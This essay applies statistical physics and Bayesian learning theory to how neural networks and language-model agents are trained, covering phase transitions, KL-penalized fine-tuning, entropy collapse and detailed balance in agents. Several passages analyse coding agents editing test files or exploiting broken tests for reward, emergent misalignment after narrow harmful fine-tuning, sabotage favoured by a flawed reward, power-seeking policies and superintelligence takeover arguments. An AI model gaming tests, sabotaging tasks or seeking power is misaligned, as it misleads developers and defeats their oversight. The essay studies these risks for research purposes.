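The learner switches from strongly favoring A to strongly favoring B between 50,000 and 60,000 data points, though neither solution has changed. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition.

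The crossover's exact position depends on the terms we dropped. If the prior favored A by an additional factor of 150, the crossover would move to about 60,000. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to computer programs, treats the learning coefficient as a starting point because the smaller terms may matter a good deal, particularly when a learner has to find a program that fits some data.

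λ can be estimated without knowing which solution training will choose, unlike the "energies" that anyone can calculate from a list of probabilities. Lau and colleagues let a network's weights wander randomly near a solution and record how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low λ. They checked the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the correct λ.

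### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent adjusts a single network to reduce its loss, and any connection with the posterior has to come from the noise in those adjustments and the network's random starting point.

The connection is clearest for Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each downhill step, equally strong in every direction. If it runs forever, it visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the total loss. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that this distribution matches the posterior only at T = 1. At T = 2, the crossover in the example would come at about 109,000 data points instead of 54,500. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds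 that a version of this process is pulled toward solutions with more room around them, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them.

The only noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) comes from sampling batches, and *Learning Capacity* (2023) treats the step size divided by the batch size as the temperature. If that is right, larger steps and smaller batches should favor simpler solutions, because a higher temperature gives entropy more weight. Lau and colleagues found this pattern in an image classifier, where larger steps and smaller batches each led to a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images.

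In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. Each time, they recorded how the network labeled 100 new images, which can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways. They then estimated the Bayesian probability of each labeling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

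The same few dozen labelings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for a given labeling usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while an average labeling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. But SGD mislabeled 1.88% of the new images on average and the Bayesian method 1.61%, and the choice of training algorithm had a small effect. The experiment is strong evidence that volume matters for simple classification, but it didn't involve anything like a goal.

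Later experiments gave conflicting results. One team drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and got worse networks than SGD produces. Another team used methods from molecular physics and found that the typical network that fits the data does about as well as a trained one. The first team had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tested training sets of intermediate size in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026).

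The experiments used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, which makes it possible to estimate how many settings have a given accuracy. The method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from accuracies it has already visited often, so that it also reaches rare ones. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical network that fit them all got 28.5% of new images right, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%, so SGD's lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. But gradient descent without random batches still led by 13.5 points, and the networks were far smaller than those in current AI systems.

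There are also networks for which volume is a bad guide. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that when a simplified kind of network is wide enough compared with its depth, most settings that fit the data don't generalize. Gradient descent must therefore contribute something that volume doesn't.

### Why training may stay out of equilibrium

Batch noise, unlike the noise in Langevin dynamics, is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights. If two weights are near the bottom of an oval valley in the loss, and the noise pushes them mostly at a slant to the valley's long axis, they tend to keep circulating around the minimum even after their probability distribution has stopped changing. This steady state is not an equilibrium, and the probability of a setting of the weights no longer depends on its loss alone. *Stochastic Gradient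 Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size settles into a steady distribution around a minimum, but how closely this matches the Bayesian posterior depends on hyperparameters such as the step size.

Exploring a whole loss landscape is harder than settling into one valley. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Even Langevin dynamics would take an unrealistically long time to do that. They estimate that randomly drawn weights would reproduce the behavior of one small language model, with 31 million parameters, about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts.

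They defend a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region depends on the volume of the larger basin around it. Similarly, the amount of rain that collects in a lake depends on the area that drains into it. Volume still matters under this hypothesis, but it is the volume of the whole basin, while λ describes the room near the basin's lowest point.

Weights also move differently during training than they would in simple diffusion, where a particle's average distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, report that weights spread faster than this early in training and more slowly later. They model late training as diffusion through porous rock, where many routes are blocked. In their model, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior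 at a different temperature, restricted by which regions SGD can reach.

Slow movement is a problem for comparing distant solutions by their free energy, though it doesn't prove that there is circulation. A network may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy, just as the molecules in a solid reach only a few of their possible arrangements.

### Reward instead of loss

Much of an agent's behavior comes from reinforcement learning, for which Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a similar formula. They replace the loss with the regret G, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the policy's own. With n now counting episodes, the free energy is

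F ≈ nG + λ ln n

A simpler policy can therefore beat one with lower regret until n / ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. The proof covers optimal policies in settings where, for example, actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. To cover a policy that is better only than its close neighbors, the proof needs a further condition that researchers have to check in each case.

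Elliott and colleagues then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. The average estimate of λ over 25 networks was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Together, regret fell and λ rose in steps, as the theory had predicted.

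This is only modest evidence that training behaves like Bayesian learning. A learner that picked up the easiest improvements first would also become better and more complicated in stages. Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between their posterior and gradient descent as an open problem. Predicting when each switch happens would be a harder test. For instance, if the last two stages differed in regret by 0.01, their values of λ would put the crossover at about 250,000 episodes, a number that a plain account of gradient descent wouldn't imply.

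### Phase transitions and emergent misalignment

Physicists identify a phase transition, such as freezing, by measuring an order parameter, a quantity that differs between the two phases. For a magnet, that quantity is magnetization. The order parameter changes more sharply in larger systems. A sudden jump in a model's test score is weaker evidence of a phase transition, because a score that counts only complete successes can jump while the underlying ability improves smoothly.

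Emergent misalignment may be a phase transition in something close to a model's goals. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that in a small version of this experiment, the weights they were training suddenly changed direction around the time the model became misaligned.

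Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this using a 14-billion-parameter model and risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the direction of its weight changes shifted abruptly around step 200, but the shift did not coincide with the bad answers. Similar shifts kept occurring later, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

Rao and colleagues also alternated harmful and safe advice to look for hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on its history. Forty safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. This looked like hysteresis, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the lengths were similar, the model could be misaligned again. The experiments used a single base model, so other models may behave differently, but they show how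 easily a feature of the data can look like a phase transition.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect varies by degrees from question to question. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts was from its average activity on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts got less malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, they averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

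Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. They found no single order parameter that worked for every dataset. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

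These results count against a single switch that turns a good model into an evil one. They don't rule out a sudden change during training, because Li and colleagues compared prompts after training had finished, and a sudden change can still affect only part of a model's behavior. To show that a real phase transition occurs, researchers would have to choose an order parameter in advance and check that the change sharpens with larger models or more data. They would also have to measure the loss and λ on both sides of the change and see whether the free energies cross. The gridworld study did part of this by measuring λ in each stage, but neither study of emergent misalignment measured it.

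### What the formula implies about goals

The entropy term in Watanabe's formula favors solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space, not goals picked at random, so the existence of many possible alien goals doesn't make any of them likely.

One of the two coding agents steers toward working software and the other toward passing tests. If every test is sound, both fit the training equally well, and their energies cancel however long training lasts. The agent with the lower λ is then favored by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 5 and a million episodes, that is 10³⁰ to 1. More episodes of the same kind would strengthen the preference for the simpler agent, which may not be the intended one. The gridworld has a real counterpart, in which a mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner learns to go to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese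 is elsewhere.

Now suppose some tests are broken and human reviewers penalize programs that exploit them. If the penalties give the agent that wants working software an advantage of 0.001 per episode, it overtakes a rival that is simpler by 5 after about 54,500 episodes. With an advantage of 0.01, it needs about 4,200. A modest amount of the right data can therefore outweigh a large difference in simplicity, as it did in CoinRun when researchers moved the coin in a few percent of episodes.

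The same arithmetic can also favor the wrong goal. If the reviewers don't notice the broken tests, the agent that exploits them earns more reward. Even if the intended goal is simpler by 5, it is then favored only for the first 54,500 episodes, and further training increasingly favors the exploiting goal. The objection that the training signal may point to the wrong goal is therefore compatible with the free-energy picture. In that case, developers need a better reward, because strengthening the energetic pull would strengthen the wrong goal.

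Elliott and colleagues also suggest that, for an agent trained in many environments, acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than learning a separate strategy for each one. The posterior could then favor the power-seeking policy even if it earned slightly less reward. This hypothesis is testable, but the gridworld doesn't test it, and it is just as easy to imagine that "do what the user asked" is the simplest policy that works everywhere.

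To settle such questions, we would need to know λ for different goals in a language model, but a goal may not have a single λ. In the gridworld, the estimate of λ gradually fell during the last stage while the mouse's behavior hardly changed, so the same behavior can have simpler and more complicated implementations.

Fine-tuning begins from one base model, so goals close to that model's existing behavior have a head start. This head start is one of the smaller terms in the formula, but it can still decide the outcome. With 6,000 examples, a difference of 5 in λ changes the free energy by about 43 units, and a head start of 50 units would outweigh it. Researchers could test how much this matters by fine-tuning many copies of a base model on data that fit two goals equally well, estimating λ for each resulting model, and checking whether the goal with the lower λ turns up more often. If it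 doesn't, they could repeat the experiment from a different base model to see whether the starting point explains the result.

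## Fine-tuning with a drift penalty, where the physics formula is exact

Developers who train a language model for reward often also penalize it for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Without the penalty, training can spoil the model's language or teach it to exploit flaws in the reward. The best possible policy under this penalty is exactly a Boltzmann distribution over outputs, whereas the free energy in Watanabe's formula compares regions of weight space.

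For a given prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a complete output drawn from π, r(y) is its reward, and π_ref is the reference model. D is the relative entropy, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π's outputs. The developer chooses β, the weight on the drift penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check.

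### Deriving the best policy

Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever number Z makes them add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into J(π), the reference model cancels out:

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. Since D is lowest only when the two distributions are equal, π* is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a proof of this kind, which also shows that any policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

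To see the physics, split the penalty into an entropy and a reference term and reverse the sign:

−J(π) = E[−r(y) − β ln π_ref(y)] − β H(π)

This has the form F = E − TS.

| Physics (with k = 1) | Penalized fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| State | A complete output y |
| Energy of a state | −r(y) − β ln π_ref(y) |
| Temperature | β |
| Entropy | H(π), the entropy of the outputs |
| Free energy | −J(π) |
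| Lowest free energy | −β ln Z |

The "energies" here are known before training, unlike Baez and Pollard's. The developer chooses the reward and β and can compute the reference probabilities, so the formula predicts the optimum. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this result in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. One of those theorists was Kappen, who later objected to the causal entropic force.

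### A rare answer with a higher reward

Z drops out when we compare two outputs, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with the exponential in place of the likelihood ratio. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

Suppose the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

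| β | Odds multiplied by | Optimal probability of the correct answer | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 0.03 |

The two answers are equally likely at β = 1/ln 99, or about 0.22. Near that value, a small change in β or in the reward can change which answer the optimal policy gives more often.

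GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They ran a small simulation with two groups of good outputs, where the less rewarded group was more common in the reference policy. From the rewards and reference probabilities, they calculated that the trained policy's preference would switch from one group to the other at a β of about 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

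For an agent that acts in many steps, the formula also gives the probability of each action. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the exponent contains the action's long-run value, including later rewards and penalties. Predicting an action therefore requires knowing what is likely to follow it.

### Old habits and lost diversity

If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. The optimal policy therefore keeps habits from pretraining that don't affect the reward. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 20 times as often as by drawing a diagram, and the reward depends only on the final number. If both methods are equally accurate, the optimal policy still uses algebra 20 times as often.

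When rewards differ even slightly, a low β leaves little diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. That β is realistic, since Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, though the "free energy" in their title refers to a reward based on how often the model's sampled answers agree.

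*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims, on the contrary, that a drift penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model keeps only a few of the good answers it could give. The paper proves that every output with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. That is true, but the probability could be 10⁻⁴³, and an output that unlikely will never be sampled in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues ask the more useful question of whether all the good answers stay likely.

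### Does training reach the optimum?

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the runs with an ordinary drift penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most of these collapsed to 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's odds, so a run that ended on 2 can't have reached that policy.

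Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning process. In their idealized model without a penalty, the log-odds of two outcomes change at the rate

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. The more common of two equally good answers gets the larger push because the model produces it more often. Suppose the model gives two correct answers 20% and 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Solving the equation shows that by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the odds between the correct ones have risen from 2 to about 14. A drift penalty pulls them back toward 2, but only weakly if β is small.

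Another explanation concerns what the network can represent. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that the usual form of the divergence makes a model concentrate on some good answers and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues had already disputed this common view, arguing that this needn't happen if the model is flexible enough to match the target distribution.

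Dymetman's toy example shows what happens when the model can't represent the optimum. The model writes three symbols, each a 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward if the first and last match. It chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't check the first symbol when choosing the last. Nine sequences earn the reward, and the optimal policy at low β would use all nine. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Large language models can use far more context than one symbol, but nobody has shown that they can represent the optimum for realistic tasks.

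The training software may not optimize the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training programs estimate the penalty from samples. One method adds the logarithm of π/π_ref directly to the loss. Its average gradient is zero, so on average it doesn't discourage drift. The method in GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also gives a biased gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the methods with unbiased gradients gave better results, including on science questions outside the training data.

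The Boltzmann form can be derived mathematically for the optimal policy. It is a hypothesis that a particular trained model is close to this form, and researchers can test it by comparing the model's odds with the formula.

### A flawed reward and an unknown goal

The formula gives reward from cheating the same weight as reward from honest success. Suppose a coding agent's reference model edits the test file once in 1,000 attempts, and doing so earns 0.5 more reward than an honest attempt. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy edits the file in about 22 of every 23 attempts. At β = 1, it does so in fewer than 2 attempts in 1,000, but the penalty then also holds back real improvements that earn the same extra reward. A drift penalty limits how far training can exploit a bad reward, but it works the same way whether the reward is good or bad.

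The formula describes how often the model produces each output. An agent trying to write working software and an agent trying to pass tests could produce the same outputs equally often, so the formula doesn't imply that the model wants reward.

The objective also covers only the prompts used in training. On other prompts, any behavior is compatible with the optimum, so what the model does there depends on how the network generalizes. This is a serious gap for predicting goals, because goals are evident mainly in new situations.

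### Falling policy entropy

Many developers now use a very small penalty or none. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, by default without a drift penalty. Policy entropy, which they measured as the average entropy of the model's choice of the next piece of text, fell almost to zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

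Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps to predict the accuracy of one family of models over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. They warn that the curve isn't universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and training data.

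They also explain why entropy fell. Entropy drops when training reinforces outputs that are already likely, and rises when it reinforces rare ones. In the two-answer example, entropy climbs from 0.06 to 0.67 as the rare answer becomes common, then drops to 0.03 as it becomes almost the only answer given. In these experiments, most high-reward outputs were already likely, so entropy mostly fell.

Entropy doesn't always fall during training. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from 2026, reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, but *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy explodes and noise overwhelms the learning signal.

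Adding a drift penalty steadied the entropy in Cui and colleagues' experiments but made performance worse. *PrAg-PO* (2026) likewise found that a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but lowered accuracy considerably. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that the penalty helps capable base models but hinders weak ones. Cui and colleagues got better results by penalizing changes only on the 0.02% of text pieces that contributed most to the fall in entropy. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8 to 52.2.

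### Random actions and open futures

The models got better at mathematics while their choices became more predictable, which counts against the idea that systems act more randomly as they become more capable. This kind of training doesn't seem to produce agents that maximize the entropy of their own actions, as the occupancy principle proposes animals do. The selective penalty's success shows that some randomness is useful during learning, but a developer had to intervene to preserve it.

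We can infer much less from falling policy entropy about causal path entropy or empowerment, which concern the futures an agent could reach. Suppose an agent can either log in to an archive of 1,000 files or stay outside, where it can do nothing. Before training it logs in half the time, and afterward it always does. The entropy of that choice falls from 0.69 nats to 0, but the agent can now always open any of the 1,000 files, which gives it an empowerment of about 10 bits. The room with eight useless levers was the opposite case.

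To find out whether training makes agents seek states that keep many outcomes reachable, researchers would have to measure reachable outcomes before and after training. The method that Song and colleagues used on web agents estimates the information carried by an agent's actual actions, which can't exceed the entropy of those actions. If training lowers that entropy, the estimate could fall even if the agent's options stay the same.

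### Eliciting or creating abilities

The formula only multiplies probabilities the reference model already assigns, so an output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this to ask whether post-training gives a model new abilities or brings out existing ones. Because language models give almost every text some tiny probability, they consider what a model can produce in practice with a limited number of attempts, which they call its accessible support. Training elicits an ability if it makes already accessible behavior more reliable, and creates one if it makes new behavior accessible.

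A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 99.6%, its benchmark score rises sharply, but Li and Liu would count this as elicitation.

Now suppose the correct solution has a probability of one in a billion. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.04, the optimal policy would produce it 99% of the time. But training would need about a billion attempts to find it once, and no update could reinforce it before then. If the solution has nine steps, each with a 10% chance, a reward for each correct step makes it much easier to find. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can create abilities when developers combine it with search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

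Li and Liu also apply the free-energy picture to supervised fine-tuning, with less success. They define the energy of an answer from the ratio between its probability in the training examples and its probability in the base model. Like Baez and Pollard's energies, it is a restatement of probabilities we already have. Li and Liu say that this interpretation needs care and that they don't assume training reaches thermal equilibrium. Their distinction between eliciting and creating is useful without the physics, although the boundary between the two depends on how many attempts we allow.

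If a developer samples a reference model 10,000 times and never sees it sabotage a task, the sabotage rate is probably below 0.03%. But if sabotage earned 1 more in reward than other behavior, a sabotage rate of 0.03% would rise to 87% under the optimal policy at β = 0.1. The developer therefore has to check what the reward favors as well as sample the reference model.

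## Equilibrium arguments about running and competing agents

Some arguments from physics predict how an agent that is already running will end up behaving, or how a competition among agents will end, without tracing the steps in between.

Physicists often predict where a system will end up without tracing how it gets there. If 20 grams of ice at 0°C goes into 200 grams of water at 60°C and no heat escapes, the water ends up at about 47°C, wherever the ice lands and however anyone stirs. The calculation needs only the masses, the starting temperatures, and the heat required to melt ice (334 joules per gram) and to warm water (4.18 joules per gram for each degree).

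The prediction requires the rules to stay the same. If someone moves the glass to a freezer, it ends up at a different temperature. The prediction also requires enough mixing. If the ice is in a sealed vacuum flask inside the glass, the final temperature is nearly the same, but reaching it could take days. For a random process that moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities, enough mixing means it can get from any state to any other. It then has only one steady state, and its starting point doesn't affect its long-run averages.

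### The ice cube and superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a melting ice cube as an example in "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", the introduction to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but the cube will almost certainly melt, because "we know where almost all paths lead" (quoted in Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*). An easy call is a forecast that doesn't depend on the details, such as that your next lottery ticket will lose. The book later says it is an easy call that humanity will not survive if people keep building more capable AI.

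Yudkowsky and Soares use the ice cube to illustrate a kind of forecast, not to derive extinction from thermodynamics. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The conclusion also depends on someone building such an AI, just as the ice melts only if someone drops it in the water, and the book asks governments to agree not to build one.

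Quirk objects that the comparison implies the kind of confidence we have in a natural law, and this objection seems right. We know how many lottery tickets there are, and people have watched a lot of ice melt, but nobody has comparable evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers no theory that data could refute.

Chess is a better comparison for part of the argument. Another of the book's easy calls is that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, though you can't predict its moves. Stockfish wins because it steers toward checkmate better than you can steer away from it, which has nothing to do with equilibrium. The example supports the premise that a superintelligence could defeat us, but it doesn't support the premise about what an AI would want, because we already know what Stockfish steers toward.

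Critics also think the path to superhuman AI matters. A December 2025 review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier says the book's scenario requires a radical discontinuity between the first artificial general intelligence and earlier systems. If progress is gradual, developers may have time to find and correct bad goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. This is a reasonable engineering worry, but the ice cube analogy is not evidence for it.

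### Detailed balance on a triangle

A more technical claim is that language-model agents behave like physical systems in equilibrium. That would require both a steady state and detailed balance, which means that every move between states is as frequent as its reverse. *The Quantum Mechanics of Rare Events* (2026) gives an example of a steady state without detailed balance, in which probability keeps circulating around a triangle of states.

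The two processes below move among states A, B and C. Each number is the chance of that move in one step, and otherwise the process stays where it is.

| Move | Balanced process | Circulating process |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C to A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Whole loop, A to B to C to A** | **0.03** | **0.216** |
| A to C | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C to B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B to A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
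| **Whole loop in reverse** | **0.03** | **0.008** |

Both processes have a steady state. The balanced one spends 20% of its time in A, 30% in B and 50% in C, and the circulating one spends a third of its time in each. But the circulating process is 27 times as likely to go around the loop in one direction as in the other.

If π(f) is the steady probability of state f and P(g | f) is the chance of moving from f to g, detailed balance says

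π(f) P(g | f) = π(g) P(f | g)

If we define a potential V(f) = −ln π(f), this becomes

ln [P(g | f) / P(f | g)] = V(f) − V(g)

The differences in V around any closed loop add up to zero, just as a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they descended. The two directions around the loop must therefore be equally likely. Researchers can check this from the transition probabilities without knowing V.

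### The study of language-model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues, a different group from the one that measured empowerment, ran this test in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025). In their first task, a language model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (A is 1, Z is 26) and has to produce another such word. The new word becomes the agent's next state, and the agent remembers nothing else.

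Three models each produced 20,000 generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13. In a separate experiment with 100 starting words, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, enough for the loop test. The data contained 140 loops of three words with measured transitions between every pair, and the two directions around these loops were about equally likely, within sampling error. GPT-5 Nano also mixed well, since 630 of its 645 words could all be reached from one another.

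The second agent used several language models to propose formulas that fit a set of measurements. Song and colleagues recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. They gave each formula the potential that minimized

S = Σ P(g | f) exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2)

which penalizes moves to a higher potential. They then compared the differences in V with the logarithms of the measured transition ratios. The correlation was 0.92.

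They also searched for a rule that calculates the potential from features of a formula, such as its complexity. The best rule had 49 parameters. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% lowered this potential, 25.83% raised it and the rest left it unchanged.

Fitting a potential produces some correlation even in random data, so the researchers repeated the fit after shuffling the transitions' destinations. They also simulated data in which detailed balance held exactly. As another control, they built agents that moved among meaningless strings of random digits.

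| Agent | Pairs of states | Correlation after shuffling | Measured correlation | Correlation with exact balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
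| Random digits, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random digits, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The first two rows are good evidence of approximate detailed balance in those tasks. The two rows with only 15 and 7 pairs add little. The correlations also leave out most of the data, because they include only pairs with transitions in both directions. In the formula task, that was about 1,400 of some 20,000 connected pairs, and pairs with a strong one-way flow would rarely be among them. Song and colleagues checked the one-way pairs separately and found them mostly consistent with detailed balance, but the check is weak because most of those pairs had only one recorded transition.

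Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The closest related work is *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, for 15 rounds. The paraphrases settled into a two-step cycle, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. Changing the prompt or switching between models at each step didn't break the cycle. This is compatible with detailed balance, because every move from A to B comes with a move back. A three-step cycle in a fixed direction would violate it. Wang and colleagues didn't test for detailed balance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the study.

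### Why the potential is not a goal

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may implicitly learn potential functions, which reflect something like how far a state seems to be from the goal. But a model could pass the test in a simpler way. Suppose its next word doesn't depend on the current one, and it produces each word g with a fixed probability q(g). Then π(f) = q(f), and both sides of the detailed balance equation equal q(f)q(g). The model passes perfectly, but its potential reflects only how often it produces each word. The real models may not work this way, but passing the test doesn't rule it out.

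A state can also have a low potential because the model often fails to leave it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from ATTITUDE, 3,480 of its 3,542 attempts gave an invalid word or ATTITUDE again, and only 31 gave PERSONAL. From PERSONAL, it went to ATTITUDE every time. Song and colleagues therefore put PERSONAL 4.7 units above ATTITUDE. Leaving out the failed attempts shrinks the gap to 0.7, so most of it comes from Claude's difficulty in finding another valid word.

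Each of these potentials also describes only one task, while a goal has to carry over to other situations. If the letters had to add up to 101, ATTITUDE would no longer be a valid answer. To show that a potential represents a goal, researchers could fit it in one setting and use it to predict behavior in another, such as one where the usual route to the preferred states is blocked. Even then, the two coding agents from earlier would have the same potential in any setting where all the tests are sound.

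Most working agents also have a memory. If an agent's state includes a log that only gets longer, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so there are no closed loops to test and detailed balance fails for every step. Researchers could ignore the log and look only at, say, the current contents of a file, but *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) warns that a reduced description need not have detailed balance even when the full system does. Agents also do things they can't undo, such as sending an email. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their description may stop being meaningful when states involve too many tool calls or interactions with the outside world.

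### Where long conversations settle

Conversations between models are another test of whether behavior has a predictable endpoint. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends to approach from many starting points. It doesn't have to be an equilibrium, and a conversation can have an attractor even while its transcript keeps growing.

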